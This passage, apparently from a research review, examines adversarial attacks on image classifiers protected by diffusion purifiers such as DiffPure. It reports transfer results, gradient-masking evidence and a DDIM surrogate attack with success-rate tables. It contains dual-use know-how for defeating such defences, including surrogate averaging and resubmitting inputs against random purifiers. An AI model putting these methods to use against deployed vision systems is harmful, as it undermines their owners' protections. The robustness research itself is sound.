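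This comparison favours their attack, because its nominal budget of 16/255 is enforced by a penalty that discourages larger changes without forbidding them. The attacked images have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value. A strict limit of 16 levels would have kept the ratio above 24 decibels. In a small test, eight people took 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. There are other reasons to find the advantage of smooth perturbations plausible, but its size under a strict budget is still unknown.

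### DiffPure's white-box record

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that DiffPure was vulnerable to transferred attacks whose perturbations contain recognisable structure, even within the budget for which its designers had claimed robustness. The study tested 23 transferred attacks against 11 defences. The defences were three simple image-preprocessing methods, HGD, NRP, DiffPure, three adversarially trained networks, PubDef and Google's commercial image-recognition service. DiffPure's designers had reported higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the best adversarially trained models of the time, by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. If those figures were right, transferred attacks should have had little chance of success at the same budgets.

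Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that a defence can overfit to attacks like those its designers used to develop it. HGD's results in the 2026 benchmark fit this conclusion well. Zhao and colleagues also warn that attacks with the same perturbation limit can differ in visibility, because almost all the transferred attacks they tested were more visible than plain PGD at the same limit.

DiffPure's failures against transferred attacks suggested gradient masking, and later white-box work supports this. The purifier's gradients are hard to use because they have to pass back through a long chain of denoising steps, which can exhaust memory, and because each run adds different noise, so a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Nie and colleagues anticipated the memory problem and computed the gradient with a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps.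 According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models, several groups have since broken diffusion purifiers by computing gradients through the whole chain in segments.

These attacks take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful one on a weakened purifier with only nine denoising steps. Accuracy fell to 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD, but the attack occupied two high-end graphics processors for two days and covered only about 16 images per processor per day, or about 64 in total. The result is also a worst-case estimate, and a random purifier sometimes causes an error on an image it would normally handle correctly. The computation required helps explain why early evaluations were too favourable, and it gives attackers a reason to prefer a surrogate that needs less.

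### Attacking one purifier through another

Wang, Zheng and colleagues built such a surrogate. They used DDIM, a faster way of running a diffusion model, to remove the noise in three large steps, so that an ordinary computer could follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Behind this purifier $g_s$ they put a standard ResNet-50 $f$, and they maximised the loss averaged over five random runs:

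$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le 4/255} \; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} L\big(f(g_s(x';\omega_k)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the random noise in run $k$. Averaging favours perturbations that work whatever noise the purifier adds. The attack took 40 steps and about 2.3 minutes per image.

They tested the perturbations on the same ResNet-50 behind eight other purifiers: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. For comparison, they ran plain PGD on the ResNet-50 as if it had no purifier. The last column shows the results with a mean filter instead of DDIM as the surrogate purifier.

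| Defence in front of the ResNet-50 | Plain PGD | Through DDIM | Through a mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% (white-box) |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
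| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |
| Average | 25.7% | 80.4% | 41.2% |

The averages include the undefended ResNet-50, which raises plain PGD's success rate. Over only the eight purifiers, plain PGD succeeds on 16.5% of images and the DDIM attack on 79.5%. Some of plain PGD's successes may be ordinary errors, since the purifiers alone caused mistakes on 2% to 13% of unattacked images.

However, ordinary error cannot explain the DDIM result, because targeted attacks show the same contrast. At 16/255, targeted PGD on the bare classifier had an average success rate of 2.4% over the eight purifiers, compared with 80.9% for the targeted DDIM attack.

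The choice of surrogate matters here much as it does with adversarially trained models. Perturbations made through a mean filter defeat the other filter but almost never get past DiffPure, whereas those made through DDIM work on everything in the table. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain this with their sensitivity maps. They argue that a strong purifier leaves few places where a perturbation can act, and that weaker purifiers leave the same places open.

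The surrogate does not have to be an exact copy. With a single denoising step, it still reached 57.6% success on DiffPure, compared with 63.6% for three steps and 64.0% for five. Averaging over more random runs made a bigger difference, raising success on DiffPure from 49.0% with one run per step to 67.4% with ten, though ten runs took about nine times as long as five.

An approximation that takes less compute works much better on filters than on diffusion models. The attacker runs the purifier forwards, then computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had used a similar approximation on thermometer encoding. From the DDIM surrogate, the attack had 77.6% success on the mean filter but only 15.8% on DiffPure. A filter changes a clean image very little, so the approximation is close, while a diffusion purifier redraws much of the detail.

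An important limit of the experiment is that the surrogate and every target share the same ResNet-50, including its weights, so only the purifier is unknown to the attacker. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifiers. They point out that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable, since perturbations made through a mean filter mostly fail on diffusion purifiers. This fairly answers the objection that the purifiers contribute nothing to the transfer, but the results don't show how often the attack would succeed against a company's private classifier. Success would probably be much lower if the classifier were also unknown, because plain PGD perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 seldom fool other standard classifiers at this budget. Four of the five diffusion targets also used the same noise level as the surrogate, which may have helped the attacker further.

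The 79.5% success rate is best read as a warning to anyone who puts a secret purifier in front of a public classifier. An owner would also gain little by keeping all eight purifiers and picking one at random for each image, because an attacker would still succeed 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% if the owner always used ContrastDiff.

Random noise in a purifier gives an attacker who can resubmit a file more chances to succeed, whereas a deterministic defence would give the same answer every time. If a perturbed image fools the classifier on 60% of random runs, three submissions produce at least one wrong label with probability $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%.

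### The unsecured classifier behind the purifier

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes, which hinders even an attacker who knows about it. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues got past every purifier on at least 58.0% of images without access to it, whereas white-box PGD succeeded on at most 42.0% against their four robust classifiers. A stronger white-box attack such as AutoAttack would narrow the difference, and the purifier attack did have the classifier's weights. Even so, a purifier's protection evidently depends much more than adversarial training's on whether the attacker has prepared for it. DiffPure stopped 94% of perturbations from an attacker who ignored it, but only 36% from one who developed the attack against a rough imitation of it.

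The designers' best reply is that a purifier does not depend on any particular attack or classifier. Nie and colleagues train the diffusion model only on ordinary images, so an owner can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 36 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training methods designed for unseen threats, when tested against kinds of attack that the defences had not trained on. The 94% is also a benefit against the many attackers who would simply download a standard model and run PGD on it.

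A purifier can work with any classifier only if its diffusion model suits the images. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a DiffPure model trained on CIFAR-10 gave robust accuracy of 89.45% on CIFAR-10 but 69.0% on CIFAR-100. Some of the drop must be because CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset, but robust accuracy also fell when a model trained on CIFAR-100 cleaned CIFAR-10 images. Anyone whose photographs look unlike those in public datasets might have to train a diffusion model from scratch, which is expensive and hard to do with a small collection.
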